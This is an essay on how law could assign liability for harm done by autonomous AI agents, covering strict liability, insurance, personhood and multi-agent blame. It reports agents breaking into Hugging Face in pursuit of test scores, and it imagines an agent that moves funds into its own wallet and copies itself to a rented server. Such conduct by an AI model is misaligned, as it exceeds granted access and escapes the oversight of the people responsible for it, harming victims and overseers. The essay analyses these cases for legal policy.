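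American law has not settled whether an AI system is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court, according to RiverBender's *Durbin, Hawley, Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. But Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) quotes a provision that makes developers liable for "failure to exercise reasonable care", under which a victim would still have to prove negligence.

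**Vicarious liability** would treat the agent like the employee in Weil's comparison. In his example of its limits, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm by handling him too roughly at the door, but not if the bouncer leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI would probably be liable for its agents, because they were trying to get the test scores it had told them to get, but probably not for an agent that broke in to pursue a goal it had picked up in training.

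This is an unfortunate place to draw the line, because safety researchers worry most about agents with unintended goals. The line would also be hard to apply, because a court would have to decide whether an agent that sacrificed its own score for the group, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, was still doing its job. However, a referee whom List quotes points out that courts already judge negligence by an objective standard, so an owner could be liable for an agent's unreasonable conduct even if the agent understood nothing about right and wrong and was not itself fit for blame.

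**Strict liability** avoids these questions. Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals, which remain dangerous even when people take care. The law makes people who do these things pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were. Suppose a developer takes every precaution that a court would expect and still has a 2% chance of causing €50 million of damage. Other people bear this expected loss of €1 million under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability. If the developer also knows of an unusual precaution that costs €300,000 and would halve the risk, strict liability gives it a financial reason to take it, because doing so cuts its expected liability by €500,000. Under negligence it would have no such reason, because no court would have expected the precaution.

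The incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the developer can pay, as it does with fines on small companies. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, starting before release, because the Hugging Face attack came out of an internal test. For risks too large to insure, he suggests that courts award punitive damages after smaller incidents, in proportion to the uninsurable harm the developer risked. If an incident did little damage but had a 1% chance of causing €90 billion in uninsurable harm, the punitive award would be €900 million. The logic is sound, but the court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. If it put the chance at 0.1%, the award would fall to €90 million, and it is hard to see what evidence the court could use to choose between the two estimates.

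Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that a panel in Washington discussed another model for insurance, the Price-Anderson Act, which governs American nuclear power. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a common fund. AI developers who shared the cost of one another's disasters would have a reason to watch one another's safety, but also to settle on standards that suit them all.

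**Legal personhood** would let victims sue the AI system. In 2017 a European Parliament report, which List quotes, recommended that the European Commission consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". List is tentatively sympathetic to the idea. To do their work, companies need the legal capacity to own property, make contracts and go to court, and he thinks some future AI systems may need it too.

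Personhood could be useful for signing contracts and still be a bad way to compensate victims. A company can limit its losses by setting up a subsidiary with few assets, and it could do the same more cheaply with an AI person. The law could require each AI person to hold enough money or insurance to compensate victims, but then that requirement would protect them and personhood would add little. Someone would also have to decide what the person is. If each of the 700 instances were a separate person, almost all would have ceased to exist before a court could hear the case. If the model's weights were the person, one judgment could bankrupt an entity that thousands of unrelated customers were using.

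### Whether it is fair to make a careful company pay

Strict liability makes a company pay even if it did nothing wrong, so it needs a justification. List justifies it by pointing to responsibility gaps. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible, or if human or corporate representatives have taken on full responsibility for what the systems do. Assets or insurance would back either arrangement, and owners or operators would be strictly liable as a fallback. He also mentions a proposal to fit AI systems with an "ethical black box", a recorder like those in aircraft, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision after an accident.

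In his reply to List, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Michael Da Silva argues that requiring machines to be moral agents demands too much. Doctors often misdiagnose patients, and a diagnostic system that made fewer mistakes would save lives even if it couldn't reason about ethics. Regulators can test such a system and withdraw it if it performs badly, so they don't need to ask whether it is a moral agent. This seems right, and List partly concedes it by offering a liability transfer as an alternative.

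Da Silva also objects to the transfer. If nobody is fully responsible for a harm, making somebody bear full legal responsibility for it burdens a person who by assumption does not deserve it. List himself says that we shouldn't blame a hurricane just to have someone to blame, and Da Silva thinks the same goes for the hospital or the programmer. There is also no obvious candidate. A company's directors partly constitute the company and have agreed to answer for it, but a programmer may lose contact with an adaptive system once it is on the market, and the hospital that bought it may not notice how it has changed. Da Silva says that if a corporate developer agrees to answer for its product, that is ordinary corporate responsibility and we need no special theory of AI.

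He would compensate patients through no-fault insurance, which pays for injuries without holding anyone liable. If developers fund it through premiums that rise with the harm their systems cause, they bear much the same cost as under strict liability. If taxpayers fund it, developers have less reason to make their systems safe.

The objection is strongest against treating strict liability as a form of blame. A company can have to pay for the accidents of a technology it profits from without having done anything wrong, just as it pays for electricity. Da Silva adds that he knows of no strict liability for harms as large as a mistaken military strike, but international treaties on nuclear accidents make the plant's operator liable without proof of fault, usually up to a limit. His objection is more convincing for individuals. A programmer who gains only a salary from the system should not have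 to pay for its disasters, and a transfer that named one employee as the responsible person would be unfair in the way he describes.

### When the agents belong to different companies

All the agents in the Hugging Face attack belonged to OpenAI, so a court would not need to know which of them had done what. Each agent's role would matter a great deal if they had belonged to different companies.

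Suppose company A's shopping agent requests prices from company B's search agent. B's agent passes the job to company C's agent, which looks them up on a small retailer's website. When an answer is late, each agent repeats its request, which slows the website further. The site goes down for a week and the retailer loses €900,000. Repeating a late request was sensible, and it would have been harmless if only one agent had done it.

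If the court finds A 50% responsible, B 30% and C 20%, and A is bankrupt, the amount the retailer recovers depends on how the law treats shared responsibility. If each company owes only its own share, the retailer gets €450,000 and bears the other half of the loss. Under joint and several liability, each company owes the victim the whole amount and can then seek contributions from the others. The retailer can collect the full €900,000 from B, and if B and C divide A's share in proportion to their own, B ends up paying €540,000 and C €360,000. This is hard on C, which might have to pay everything if B went bankrupt too, and many American states have restricted joint liability for this reason. But B and C, unlike the retailer, chose to connect their agents to other companies' agents, and they could have asked whether those companies were insured.

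The retailer may not be able to prove whose requests brought the site down. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the pellet was not his, reasoning that the two had put the injured man in this position. AI companies can supply the missing evidence more easily than the hunters could, because they can keep logs of what their agents did. But both hunters had been careless, so the retailer could use the same argument against A, B and C only if it could show that each had been careless, or if a statute made them strictly liable.

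The companies may already have agreed among themselves who bears the loss. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can protect the provider from claims by its customers, but not from claims by the retailer, who never signed it. In practice, it may still move the cost from a rich developer to a small business that cannot change the model.

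Responsibility can also spread down a chain when a developer publishes a model, a second company modifies it and a third builds an agent with it. Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make the developer liable by default, however careful it was. This default would apply when an AI system does something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it, and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or was negligent. When a single agent causes the harm, the victim would then always have someone to sue. In the retailer's case, three developers might each be liable by default, and the court would still have to hold them jointly liable or divide the loss among them.

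### An impossibility theorem about dividing responsibility

Perhaps no division would be acceptable. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove this for humans and sufficiently autonomous AI agents that influence one another. They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares, which AI agents can hold as well as people, and impose four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome have a share.
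- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome given what they did and what they knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1.

The theorem applies only if there is a feedback loop containing at least one human and one AI agent. In one of their examples, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model. They measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.9 on both has an autonomy of 0.81. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop. No division of responsibility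 satisfies the axioms if:

*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two members and 0.75 for a loop of four. The proof uses an outcome that only the members of the smallest loop can affect, so attributability gives everyone else a share of zero. According to the proof, each member can foresee the outcome with a probability of at most 1 − *a*, because foreseeing it means predicting an autonomous agent. The foreseeability bound limits each member's share to that probability, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). When *a* is above the threshold, this total is less than 1, and completeness fails.

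In a loop of four members with an autonomy of 0.81, each member can bear at most 19% of the responsibility and the group at most 76%, which leaves 24% unassigned. In a loop of two, 62% is unassigned. The impossibility therefore arises because the capped individual shares cannot add up to the whole, and it does not depend on non-vacuity.

The foreseeability bound is difficult to accept. Suppose a driver has a 0.1% chance of hitting a cyclist on a journey, and texting raises it to 2%. The driver texts and hits a cyclist. Under the bound, the driver bears at most 2% of the responsibility. If nobody else contributed, nobody bears the other 98%. The axioms therefore conflict even in a case with no AI and no loop.

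Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold, but this relies on assuming that the members' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1. Most accidents are unlikely, so the assumption usually fails. They support the cap partly by citing legal work on scaling liability to a probability, but that work uses the probability that the defendant caused the harm. For the driver, that probability is (2 − 0.1)/2, or 95%. A court would normally ask only whether the driver should have foreseen the danger and, if so, award the cyclist full damages.

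Existing liability rules avoid the theorem's result by giving up an axiom. Non-vacuity holds in every row of the next table if the minimum it requires is low enough.

| Rule | Attributability | Foreseeability bound | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for one member of the loop | kept | dropped | kept |
| Strict liability for a developer outside the loop | dropped | dropped | kept |
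| Joint liability, each member owing the whole | kept | dropped | dropped, since the shares add up to *n* |
| The victim bears whatever is left over | kept | kept | dropped |

Joint liability breaks completeness only technically, because the victim still collects no more than the full loss. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint liability both as a precedent for sharing responsibility and as evidence that the law requires full allocation. But the law achieves full allocation by making people pay for more than they could individually foresee, which is evidence against Tibebu and Shemtaga's cap.

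The developer outside the loop breaks attributability only because the model treats the developer's training of an agent as part of the fixed background, so the developer's actions have no effect in the model. The argument that outsiders cannot affect the outcome is also doubtful, because an outsider could change what the loop does by sending it different information, even if every member's way of responding stayed the same.

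Tibebu and Shemtaga report that experiments on 3,000 synthetic cases confirmed their predictions without exception, but no other result was possible. They generated the cases at random and calculated the unallocated share as 1 − *n*(1 − *a*), which is positive exactly when *a* is above the threshold. They say that the experiments check only whether the model is internally consistent, and that someone still has to measure autonomy in real systems.

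The theorem would not apply to the attack on Hugging Face if the agents influenced only one another during it. Tibebu and Shemtaga count a system without a mixed loop as governable at any level of autonomy, so a developer could pass their test by removing the human from the loop, which would not make anyone easier to hold to account. The theorem does state precisely an old argument for strict liability, that if people never have to pay for more than they could foresee, victims will bear the rest.

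### Finding the agent at fault

A court dividing the retailer's loss, or companies seeking contributions from one another, must still work out which agent went wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could do this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the agent responsible and the step at which it made its decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have made the task succeed, and if several qualify, the earliest counts.

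The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Giving the model the whole record at once worked best for finding the agent but not for finding the step.

Later methods improved on this. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a model infer a hidden cause, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. It found the right step in 47.5% of the records from automatically generated systems and 29.3% of those from hand-built ones, compared with 16.7% and 12.1% for the baseline method. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model partly on failures that its developers created by inserting mistakes into successful runs, and it beat much larger general models by up to 18%. These results all come from 2025 models, and current ones may do better. But the benchmark's records are far shorter than those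 of the Hugging Face agents, many of which ran to millions of tokens.

A civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, and a method that is right 53.5% of the time barely meets that standard on average. If the retailer had used the method to choose a single defendant, the retailer would have had a good chance of suing the wrong company. The method could still help investigators decide where to look first.

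The benchmark allows for only one culprit, a deeper problem that better accuracy wouldn't fix. If A's agent and B's agent each sent enough requests to bring the site down on its own, correcting just one would have changed nothing, so neither made a decisive mistake. The same difficulty arises when five directors vote unanimously to cut safety checks. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite a test of causation by the legal scholar Richard Wright that deals with both cases. Under this test, an action counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, as both agents' requests were. If correcting either agent alone would have saved the site, then under the benchmark, the blame goes to whichever acted first, but a court might reasonably blame the one whose owner could have prevented the problem more cheaply.

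Joint liability reduces what the victim has to prove. The retailer could recover its loss by showing that the three companies' agents had caused it together. The companies, which have access to the logs, could then argue over how much each should pay. A company that kept no logs would do badly in that argument, so all three have a reason to keep good ones.

### Agents that nobody owns up to

All these rules assume that the victim can find a company to sue. Lopez (2026), the founder of an advocacy group called the AI Rights Institute, observes in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez then imagines an agent called Lucy that has moved money into a wallet only it controls and copied itself to a rented server. Nobody has documented such an agent, but Lopez claims that no current technology would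 prevent one.

Most agents without an identifiable owner will probably be more ordinary than Lucy. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the July attack and still could not tell which model was behind it, according to Weil. It found out five days after announcing the intrusion, when OpenAI came forward. A less forthcoming company, or a criminal running an open model at home, might have said nothing. The person who launched the agent would still be legally liable, but that is little help to a victim who can't identify them.

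One response is to give agents verifiable identities. Lopez describes the Agent Name Service, launched as a Linux Foundation project in November 2026, which aims to let people check who is behind an agent, much as they can for a website. Websites could then refuse agents that don't identify themselves. This would help the retailer, whose trouble came from ordinary commercial agents, but an agent that breaks in with stolen credentials won't reveal its own identity.

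The case for legal personhood looks stronger for Lucy than for agents with owners, because Lucy has money and nobody else to answer for it. But a court would need a way to take the money, and declaring Lucy a person wouldn't give the court the key to its wallet. The court could order the hosting company to shut down the server without making Lucy a legal person, though copies might survive elsewhere.

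Victims could still get compensation, as people injured by hit-and-run drivers often do. In Britain, motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays when the driver is uninsured or untraceable. AI developers could pay into a similar fund. But careful developers would then pay for agents that careless ones had lost track of, and a developer that recognised its own model in an unsolved attack would save money by keeping quiet. The fund would therefore need the power to recover its payments from any developer it later traced, and to charge much more if that developer had known its model was involved and failed to report it.
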